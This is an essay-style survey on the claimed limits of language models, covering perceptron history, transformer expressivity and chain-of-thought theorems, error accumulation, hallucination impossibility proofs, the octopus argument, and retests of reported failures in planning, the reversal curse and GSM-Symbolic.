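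The book was only one reason for the decline of neural networks. By 1961 engineers knew that networks with several layers could compute any logical function, but they had no dependable way to train the inner layers. Groups at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute tried to find one, failed, and had largely moved to other work by the mid-1960s. In the 1980s researchers trained a network with an inner layer to compute XOR. Papert notes that this took 2,232 repetitions of the training cycle, which he thought unimpressive. In 1969 the field had lacked a training method, but nobody had proved that one could not be found.

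In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert predicted that networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, would fail to scale up. They had no theorem to support this prediction. Developers now train the largest language models by gradient descent.

### Transformers that answer in one pass

The perceptron theorems don't cover transformers, which have many trainable layers. But developers fix the number of layers in advance, so a transformer that has to answer with its next token goes through the same number of rounds of computation for an input of ten digits as for one of ten thousand.

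In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020), Michael Hahn analysed an idealised transformer in which each attention unit attends to exactly one position. He proved that, for any such model, one can fix some of the digits of a long string so that the output depends on only a few of the others. Parity depends on every digit, so the model must compute it incorrectly for some long strings.

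Hahn showed that in transformers that spread their attention over many positions, as real ones do, changing one digit out of n shifts the output by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In a string of ten thousand digits, a change that ought to reverse the answer barely shifts the output, so the model's confidence in the correct answer can be little better than chance.

This part of the argument assumes that no step in the network can magnify a small difference without limit. Layer normalisation, which practical transformers use to rescale the numbers in each layer, can in principle do this. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, David Chiang and Peter Cholak (2022) set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computed parity correctly, and used layer normalisation to make its answers confident. Training may still not find such weights. In *Why are Sensitive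 Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Mark Rofin (2024) argue that they are hard to find because slight changes to them ruin the result. The engineers of 1961 had a similar problem, because their network could compute the function but they had no good way to train it.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit that layer normalisation does not remove. It applies to transformers that store numbers with a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. In one pass, such a transformer can compute only what a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable number of units can compute. A threshold circuit consists of units like those in a perceptron. The two-layer parity network is one such circuit, so the theorem does not rule out transformers computing parity.

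Merrill and Sabharwal's result bears on tasks that seem to need a long chain of dependent steps. Suppose someone swaps five cups, two at a time, and asks where each one is after a thousand swaps. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can answer this for lists of swaps of every length. In that case, no transformer of the kind they studied could do it in one pass, however much training data it had.

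A transformer that writes before it answers can use more than one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the text serves as a memory. To find the parity of 1011, the model can write "odd, odd, even, odd", where each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit. For the cups, it can write down the arrangement after every swap.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) prove how much written steps add. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length, a transformer can handle parity, the cups, and any other task that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do. If the number can grow as a polynomial of the input's length (its square or cube, say), transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These include sorting, solving linear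 equations and most routine computing work.

The single-pass theorems limit the computation behind each token, and they still matter for a product that has to reply immediately. They never limited what a reasoning model can do over a whole answer, or what a model can do by calling a program that counts the 1s.

### Do errors accumulate?

Each written step is also a chance to make a mistake. LeCun has built an argument against language models on this, separate from his broader case that they lack a world model. In talks from 2023 he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

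| Error rate per step | Faultless after 100 steps | Faultless after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% (99% of the errors repaired) | 99% | 90% |

With an error rate of 1% per step, only about one answer in 23,000 is still faultless after 1,000 steps. If the model or some other program repairs 99% of the errors, the chance of a faultless answer still declines exponentially, but much more slowly, falling to 37% after 10,000 steps instead of after 100.

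The argument can be restated without assuming independence. Let e, which can now vary between steps, be the chance of an error at a step given that every earlier step was right. The product of the (1 − e) values is then the exact chance of a faultless answer. That chance shrinks exponentially only if the error rates stay above some fixed level as the answer gets longer.

An average error rate of 1% doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a model makes no errors on 90% of problems and goes wrong at one step in ten on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but 90% of its 1,000-step answers contain no errors, whereas LeCun's formula gives 0.004%. Errors are likely to cluster somewhat in practice, because finishing a common word is much easier than choosing the next move in a proof.

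A model can make a mistake partway through a problem and still get the right answer. When it tracks parity digit by digit, one slip reverses its running answer and a second slip reverses it back. If slips are independent and happen at 1% of steps, the final answer for 100 digits is right 57% of the time, although only 37% of attempts contain no slips. Because the slips cancel only by luck, this helps little on longer inputs, and for 1,000 digits the final answer is no better than a coin toss. A model that rereads and corrects its work can do far better.

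*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) replaces the constant error rate with a measure of how the parts of an output depend on one another. The accumulated error stays below a bound when the dependence is mostly between neighbouring tokens, which Majumdar says is true of computer code. In free-form writing, distant parts depend on one another, and the accumulated error cannot fall below a certain level. A verifier that periodically checks and corrects the text reduces the error.

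The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows how much correcting errors can matter. An author who made no corrections would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million faultless lines. Alpöge and Claude produced a correct proof of that length within six weeks, presumably by fixing many errors. LeCun's formula still describes a system that never revises what it writes. The collapse of some reasoning models on long puzzles may seem to confirm the formula, but the test set-up can also cause such a collapse.

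### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Researchers have given two proofs that hallucination is inevitable, one from the theory of computation and one from statistics.

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli (2024) argue from the theory of computation, using diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century. They put all the models in one list and all possible questions in another. They then define the "correct" answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

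Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give the same proof in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* and conclude that hallucination-free language models are "mathematically impossible". They add that each model errs on infinitely many questions. Their formula doesn't prove this because it covers each model only once, but using a list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

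This theorem applies to every later computer program, because it covers anything that computes, including a pocket calculator. Its weakness is that the mathematician makes up the "correct" answers to contradict the models. Nobody needs to know these answers, and the theorem does not show that any model is wrong about chemistry or history.

Mohsin and colleagues also prove a result about a question that people do care about, whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can answer this correctly for every program. If a language model gave only finitely many wrong answers, someone could put the right answers to those cases in a table and use the model for all the others. The table and the model together would be the program that Turing proved impossible, so the model must give infinitely many wrong answers.

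This result assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid false statements, though it will leave some questions unanswered. Mohsin and colleagues argue that the result matters in practice because users ask whether a loop in their code will terminate. But Turing's theorem rules out only a single method that works for all programs, and software tools can already prove that many ordinary loops terminate.

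A system can also be wrong on infinitely many inputs and still be wrong very rarely, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but only seven between one and a million, inclusive. Majumdar makes a similar point about the diagonalisation proofs, which show that failures must occur but not how often to expect them on a given task.

The statistical proofs do produce numbers, but for fewer systems. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala (2023) consider models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text they learned from. Such a model is calibrated, roughly as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a base model, which has had no post-training, towards calibration.

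Their theorem is about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a fact that appears nowhere else in it, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text from the same source will be new, by a rule that Turing and I. J. Good developed. A calibrated model has to match this rate, so about 20% of the birthday statements it produces will give facts that weren't in its training text. The model can't tell which of these are true, and since each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, nearly all of them will be false.

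In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of error. They prove that a base model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it judges whether a statement is valid, apart from some correction terms. They deny that every language model has to hallucinate, since a program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know" would never do so. Xu and colleagues would count "I don't know" as a failure to match the correct answer, so the two papers disagree mainly about the definition of hallucination.

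Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also explain why hallucination can persist after post-training. Most benchmarks give no points for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They suggest that evaluators announce a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 90% confident. Developers and evaluators could adopt this rule now, so this cause of hallucination is not a limit in principle.

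Neither kind of proof shows how often a particular chatbot makes things up. The computability results apply to the chatbot but are compatible with almost any error rate on the questions people ask. The statistical results give a minimum rate for a calibrated base model, but a deployed assistant has been through post-training, may be able to search the web, and can decline to answer. Its error rate also depends on how often users ask about obscure facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people.

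### Limits that survive scaling

Mohsin and colleagues list five limitations of language models that they think no amount of data and computing power can remove: hallucination, poor use of long inputs, weak reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents and poor coordination of text with images. They trace all five to the theory of computation, information and learning.

The support for these claims is uneven. The halting-problem proof covers every program, but the causes given for poor use of long inputs include a shortage of long training examples and the way models encode a token's position, both of which developers can change. The claim that language models favour completing patterns over true inference rests on the pretraining objective, but developers of reasoning models add a different objective by rewarding correct answers.

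Another proof shows that a model needs an enormous number of examples to learn a large set of arbitrary facts, because no pattern connects the facts and it must learn each one separately. The proof applies to any learner that has to hold the facts in memory, but not to a model that can look them up.

Majumdar's theorem is about tasks, so it applies to models of any size or design. For each task, Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can remove. Suppose that four answers are equally likely and the prompt rules out two. Identifying the right answer takes two yes-or-no questions, and the prompt settles one of them, so the ceiling is 0.5. No model can exceed the ceiling, because processing the prompt can't add information to it.

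For formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code, the ceiling is 1, so this theorem puts no limit on them. For factual questions, the ceiling may be below 1 because the prompt lacks information that a search or a clarifying question can supply. For creative writing, part of the gap is permanent because what counts as right depends on the reader's taste. Majumdar finds the expected pattern in published benchmark results. Mathematics scores that have stopped rising are nearly perfect, while most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum.

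A human writer who saw only the same prompt would face the same ceiling. The ceiling limits how well anyone can predict a particular target text, but a poem can be excellent without matching the one the examiner had in mind. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that people will keep writing better than machines.

### Form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) make a philosophical argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. They use "form" for the marks and sounds of a language, and "meaning" for the relation between these and something outside language. A system that learns only by predicting text has access only to form, so they conclude that this training "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

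In their best-known illustration, a clever octopus taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. It learns the patterns in their messages and then starts to impersonate one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful advice, because it has never encountered bears or sticks.

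Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds Bender and Koller's argument convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", but not all. He adds that the argument alone can't be used to predict how well a model will do at tasks that take place entirely in language. A translation program that had built a detailed internal model of the world from text alone, and used it for every sentence, could produce excellent translations and still lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. The argument also doesn't support strong predictions about systems that train on images as well as text.

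Later papers turned this claim about meaning into one about performance. Bowman quotes one (Utama and colleagues, 2020) that cites Bender and Koller for the finding that language models succeed at tasks by exploiting biased patterns in the data. Another (Jang and Lukasiewicz, 2021) cites them correctly, but does so to motivate a new way of training on text. If Bender and Koller are right, no such method can help, because the model is still trained only on form. Bowman calls this kind of mistake underclaiming, which means describing AI systems as less capable than the evidence shows.

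Those who cite the octopus story as a forecast are not entirely to blame, since the octopus fails at a task that takes place in text. As a forecast, the story has held up poorly, because chatbots that have learned from far more text than two islanders could ever exchange will give usable advice about bears. This doesn't affect the argument about meaning, which does not depend on the quality of the advice.

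### Learning to behave like a human

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a proof that would rule out much more. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning and has every advantage. She can draw as many perfect examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

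Dr Ingenia has to meet a very low standard. If 2 out of 10 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a random choice succeeds 20% of the time. She needs only a reasonable chance of finding a program, below some maximum size, that does slightly better. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning. Their Ingenia Theorem is that it is intractable, meaning that the time and data any method needs grow beyond all practical limits as the situations become more complex.

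The proof links the problem to Perfect-vs-Chance, which theorists already knew to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives examples of inputs labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that size does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, the solver could run it on the labelled examples several times and test the best resulting program on new ones. If that program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if it didn't, there would be none. The solver would then have solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so Dr Ingenia's method can't exist.

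Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent part of it, such as language. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say better tests will expose them.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof would apply equally to tasks that machines have already learned. The mathematics stays the same if human behaviour is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The theorem would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

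Guerzhoy traces the error to a change in where the examples come from. In the description of Dr Ingenia's problem they come from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources designed to defeat a learner, such as the output of a cryptographic scrambling function. Human behaviour is far more regular than that. Chess players, for instance, nearly always follow the rules. The proof shows that no method can learn efficiently from every source, which theorists had known for decades, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the sources that can't be learned efficiently.

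Van Rooij and colleagues say that their result understates the real difficulty, because actual engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that the result does not set a minimum for the real difficulty, because they made her problem easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring a method that works for every source.

A defender of the proof could argue that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy doubts that this would repair the proof. If the examples include what people write on the paper, the task may become much easier to learn, for much the same reason that written steps help a transformer with parity. If the examples leave out the writing, the task becomes artificial, like predicting coded messages without the key.

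Guerzhoy also points out that real learning methods have built-in tendencies that suit some data better than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design that suited natural images. Nobody has proved that a design equally suited to human behaviour exists, and Guerzhoy does not claim that learning will produce human-like AI.

A theorem applies to all systems that meet its premises, and only to those. The Ingenia Theorem holds for any future method that has to learn from every source a computer can sample. Whether the same limit applies to a system that has to learn only from people remains open until someone shows that human behaviour is among the sources that are hard to learn.

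## Reported failures retested on later models

Most reported AI failures were observed in tests of particular models rather than proved mathematically. The direct way to learn whether later models fail too is to test them, and researchers have done this for several well-known failures, most extensively in planning.

### Planning, from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

In a planning task, the solver is given a starting state, a goal and a set of permitted actions, and has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. Putting B on C first meets part of the goal but leaves A at the bottom of the pile. A correct plan puts C on the table, then B on C, then A on B.

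Planning researchers write such tasks in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), a formal notation for stating the conditions and effects of every action, so a program can check a proposed plan step by step. Other programs, called classical planners, search for plans.

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University built PlanBench, a benchmark of such tasks for language models. In 2023 they reported that GPT-4, the best model they had tested, found correct plans about 12% of the time on average. The models failed almost completely on obfuscated tasks, in which "pick up" might become "attack" while the rules stayed the same. The group drew conclusions about language models as a class, and one of its 2024 papers has a title that begins "LLMs Can't Plan".

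Later that year the same group tested o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block-stacking tasks and 52.8% of the obfuscated ones. But the block-stacking tasks in PlanBench are small, with at most five blocks, and they had been public long enough to have been in the model's training data.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp dealt with both problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. The block-stacking tasks had up to 477 blocks, and plans could run to more than 1,000 steps. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and the validation program VAL checked every plan. Three classical planners attempted the same tasks with 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. The obfuscated versions of the tasks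 replaced every name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Standard tasks solved (of 360) | Obfuscated tasks solved (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
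| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more standard tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore false of the best recent ones, which made their plans without tools.

The totals combine very different results across domains. In Childsnack, where the solver makes and serves sandwiches to children with allergies, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks and the best planner solved 31. In Rovers, which involves coordinating vehicles on another planet, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34. Any valid plan counted, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners still have a decisive advantage there. The planners also need far less computation, since they run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds. They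 might have solved more tasks if the time limit had been longer than 30 minutes.

Results still varied widely between models in a second study, *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues published in December 2025 and later updated with newer models. The study used four parts of PlanBench. Without help, Gemini 3 Flash solved between 97% and 99% of the tasks in each part. GPT-5.4 solved between 7% and 49%, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model from the same company, averaged 77%. Gemini's results therefore don't support a general claim that language models can now plan, because GPT-5.4 did badly in the same tests.

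The grading was less reliable than in the other study. GPT-5-mini compared each answer with a reference plan, so it may have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the success rates varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. The gap between the two models was far larger, and GPT-5-mini graded both.

On 108 abstract puzzles in *A2RBench* (2026), GPT-5 got 38% right using about 3,200 tokens per puzzle, and GPT-5.4 got 23% right using about 1,000. GPT-5.4 may have scored lower because it reasoned less. But the length of the reasoning can't fully explain the scores, because GPT-5.2 used as many tokens as GPT-5.4 and got only 18% right.

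### Adversarial reading questions

SQuAD is a collection of reading questions, each about a paragraph from Wikipedia. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to the paragraphs. For a question about the quarterback in a certain Super Bowl, the added sentence might mention another quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". The added sentences did not fool people, but AI systems at the time often named the wrong quarterback.

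Bowman compares the best of those systems with later ones, using F1, a score out of 100 for how closely the words of an answer match the correct ones. ReasoNet, from 2017, scored 81 on the ordinary questions but only 39 and 50 on two adversarial versions. In 2019, XLNet scored 89 on the ordinary questions and 69 and 77 on the adversarial ones. The misleading sentences had lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 and 31 points, and they still lowered XLNet's by 20 and 12.

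Researchers nevertheless kept citing the 2017 result as if it described current models. Bowman points to an award-winning paper from 2020 that used it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems". A statement that the newer systems also scored lower on such questions, with the 2019 figures, would have been accurate. Bowman, writing in 2021, knew of no results from more recent models.

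### The reversal curse

In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues described the "reversal curse". A model that has learned "A is B" in training often can't supply A when asked about B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers also trained models on invented facts stated in only one order, and those models almost never answered correctly in the other order. Models had no such difficulty when the fact was in the prompt, so the problem lies in retrieving what they learned in training.

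In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original text up to the crucial word and seeing whether it continued correctly. They then asked about the fact in both directions. With reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. With reasoning on, the gap narrowed from 9 points to 2.

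These scores can't be compared with GPT-4's 33% to measure progress, because the tests used different facts. But they show that the asymmetry still exists in a frontier model from 2025, and that reasoning removes most of it. When Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, so the models had learned the connection in both directions and had trouble only in producing the name unaided.

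Training on invented facts is a stricter test, since a fact from Wikipedia may well appear in both orders in the training data. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a model with one billion parameters. When trained only on statements such as "Alice's husband is Bob", the model almost never got the reverse right. With differently constructed training data, it succeeded half the time.

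The original failure is thus easy to reproduce in 2026 if one also reproduces its cause. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) still calls the reversal curse a fundamental failure. "Fundamental" is too strong if it means that the models' design makes the failure unavoidable, because Ma and colleagues prove that even a single-layer transformer can overcome it with the right training data. A narrower claim still holds: a model trained on a fact in only one direction will usually be poor at recalling it in the other.

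### GSM-Symbolic

GSM8K is a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Most of the 25 models tested did worse on the variants than on the originals, although the difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. The problem about Oliver's kiwis comes from a second test, GSM-NoOp, which added an irrelevant remark to each problem and cut accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers saw their results as support for the hypothesis that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate solutions they have seen.

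Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-examined 20 of the original models to see whether the drop on the variants could be due to chance. On a set of 100 problems, a model that gets 85% of such problems right in the long run can easily score anywhere from 78 to 92. After allowing for some templates being harder than others, they found a statistically significant difference in only 8 of the 20 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and once they allowed for this, the difference was no longer significant in four of those eight.

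A result that isn't significant may still be real. In the first study, 21 of the 25 models scored better on the originals than they typically did on the variants, which hints at a real effect. But all the models were tested on the same hundred originals, so if those happened to be slightly easier, every model would have scored better on them. The drop held up in eight models, but seemingly for different reasons. In one small model, phi-2, the drop disappeared when it could write a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests that it was bad at arithmetic rather than at working out what to do. Długosz and colleagues found only two models whose results looked like pure reliance on learned patterns.

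None of this concerns newer models or the irrelevant remarks. Apple never released its GSM-NoOp problems, which contain those remarks, so outsiders can't repeat that test exactly. The closest retest is *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an online post whose author was tired of people sharing the 2024 results as though they applied to current models. For this retest, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote irrelevant remarks for 945 problems. GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did markedly worse when the remarks were added, much as the 2024 models had.

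Another model, GPT-5.5, then sorted the remarks and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. It accepted a remark that four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, but rejected as ambiguous one that the goods had cost €12 each last month. On the 117 remaining problems, no model lost more than about two points, which is within the range of chance. That includes GPT-4o, which had fallen from 94.9% to 63.0% in Apple's original test, so progress in later models can't explain its recovery. If GPT-5.5 sorted the remarks fairly, much of the 2024 failure came from the questions.

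The filter may not have been fair. If language models share a tendency to treat idle remarks as instructions, then GPT-5.5 has it too, and would have thrown out as "ambiguous" exactly the remarks that mislead other models, even ones most people would probably ignore, such as a mention of last month's price. A second, more lenient model kept 36% of the remarks, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero, which slightly eases this concern. To settle the question, people would have to sort the remarks.

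### Failures that persisted

Models still learn language from far more text than children do, and the gap has so far widened as models have improved. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. A token is a little shorter than a word on average, so GPT-3's training text was over 2,000 times as long as what a child hears, and Qwen3's was over 200,000 times as long. Developers may be using more text than models need to learn language, and much of it covers things no child knows. Children also learn from what they see and touch, and from how people respond to them.

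Researchers had also reported by 2023 that language models do poorly on obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that a lack of room to store such facts, which many had assumed was the cause, is no longer the main problem. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% for the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall only 63% of the stored facts from the obscure pages, compared with 85% from the popular ones. Reasoning roughly halved that gap.

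Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts. The standard was strict, since a model had to do well on four questions about a fact, two in each direction. The failure has persisted through several generations of models, but its main cause has changed, so a forecast that bigger models would fix it by storing more would now rely on the wrong cause.

Models also still rely on familiar names. When the names in planning tasks were obfuscated, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 6% fewer. But Gemini's reasoning was much longer on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached the limit of 65,536 tokens.

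### Why failures disappear

Larger scale helps most when a model lacks knowledge. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts missing from Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the share of facts that a model had stored and could not recall rose, partly because the larger models had stored more facts that they could fail to recall. On adversarial SQuAD, the gains came with pretraining, which XLNet had and the 2017 systems lacked.

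Developers can also train a model on what it gets wrong, as Ma and colleagues did with reversed facts, but this doesn't always work. Pennino et al. (2025), in *From Reasoning to Code*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and tested the result on the hardest GSM-Symbolic problems. Their standard method reduced accuracy, in one setting from 59% to 20%. In another setting, a version that accounted for answer length and dropped a penalty for diverging from the original model raised accuracy from 30% to 67%.

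Reasoning at answer time probably explains much of the improvement in planning from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, though the two models also differ in other ways. The cleanest evidence comes from testing GPT-5 with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 points on direct ones. A failure that reasoning fixes comes back whenever someone turns the reasoning down to save time or money.

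Tools can overcome a failure without any improvement in the model. In one experiment by La Malfa and colleagues, GPT-4o solved none of the tasks in Floortile, where robots paint a floor in a set pattern. When a team of agents running on GPT-4o translated each task into the planning language PDDL and passed it to a classical planner, the combined system solved 44%. The same arrangement solved nothing in Childsnack, and on long versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 78% to 20%.

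Finally, the failure may only seem to have disappeared. Benchmarks are public, developers collect training text from all over the internet, and a model trained on the answers can repeat them.

### Telling a repaired ability from a memorised test

The basic check is to test the model on new problems of the same kind. A model that scores 95% on the published problems and 94% on the new ones has the ability, but if its score drops to 50% on the new ones, it has probably memorised much of the test. The new problems must be as hard as the published ones, and those in GSM-Symbolic were harder because they used larger numbers. Both sets must also be large enough to rule out chance.

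Testers can use new problems to check for memorised answers, but a model may also have memorised a method. On the block-stacking tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, a well-known method that always works but can take more moves than necessary. A model that has learned this method can stack blocks by any practical standard. It may still fail at an unfamiliar kind of task, so a tester who wants to measure general planning ability also has to disguise the domain or invent a new one.

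Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the structure of the obfuscated tasks alone, but it never recognised the other four domains. Recognition explains little of its score, however. If its success had depended on recognition, it should have lost many more tasks in the domains it didn't recognise. Obfuscation reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

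A tester can also look inside the model. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through a change in training. The models answered correctly in both directions, but they seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" as two separate entries, and they learned the reverse only if the training had made them predict A. Someone who saw only their good scores might wrongly expect them to reverse a fact they had been trained on in only one direction.

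### Which failures get retested

Bowman remarks in a footnote that developers try to preserve each success in the next generation of models and fix each failure. Evidence that an older model could do something is therefore a better guide to its successors than evidence that it couldn't. The puzzle scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 show that this is only a tendency, since a model may lose some abilities when its developer shortens its reasoning to cut costs.

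The tendency should be strongest for failures that developers have heard of, so the cases above are a biased sample. Planning, the reversal curse and GSM-Symbolic became famous, so other researchers retested them and developers had a reason to work on them. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 that discuss limitations of language models. The retests on record cover a tiny part of that literature. If famous failures disappear more often because people work on them, predictions based on them will be too optimistic about how soon obscure failures will disappear, such as mistakes in a little-used language or a specialised trade.

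Fame could also bias the sample in the other direction, if failures become famous because they are hard to fix. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by drawing a few hundred reported failures at random from such a collection and retesting all of them on current models.

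## When the test set-up causes the failure

A model's failure can also disappear when only the test changes. The best-known dispute about this began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study of reasoning models by researchers at Apple. Within days, some commentators cited it as proof that such models cannot reason, while others called the experiment broken.

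### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues wanted tasks that they could make harder in small steps and that models were unlikely to have memorised. They chose four puzzles, each with an adjustable size N. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue pieces in a row swap ends by sliding into the one empty space or jumping over a single piece of the other colour. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth, Blocks World, is a block-stacking puzzle.

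The number of moves grows fastest in Tower of Hanoi. The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg, so a solver with N disks has to move N − 1 disks there, move the largest, and then move the N − 1 disks back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2ᴺ − 1. Ten disks need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767.

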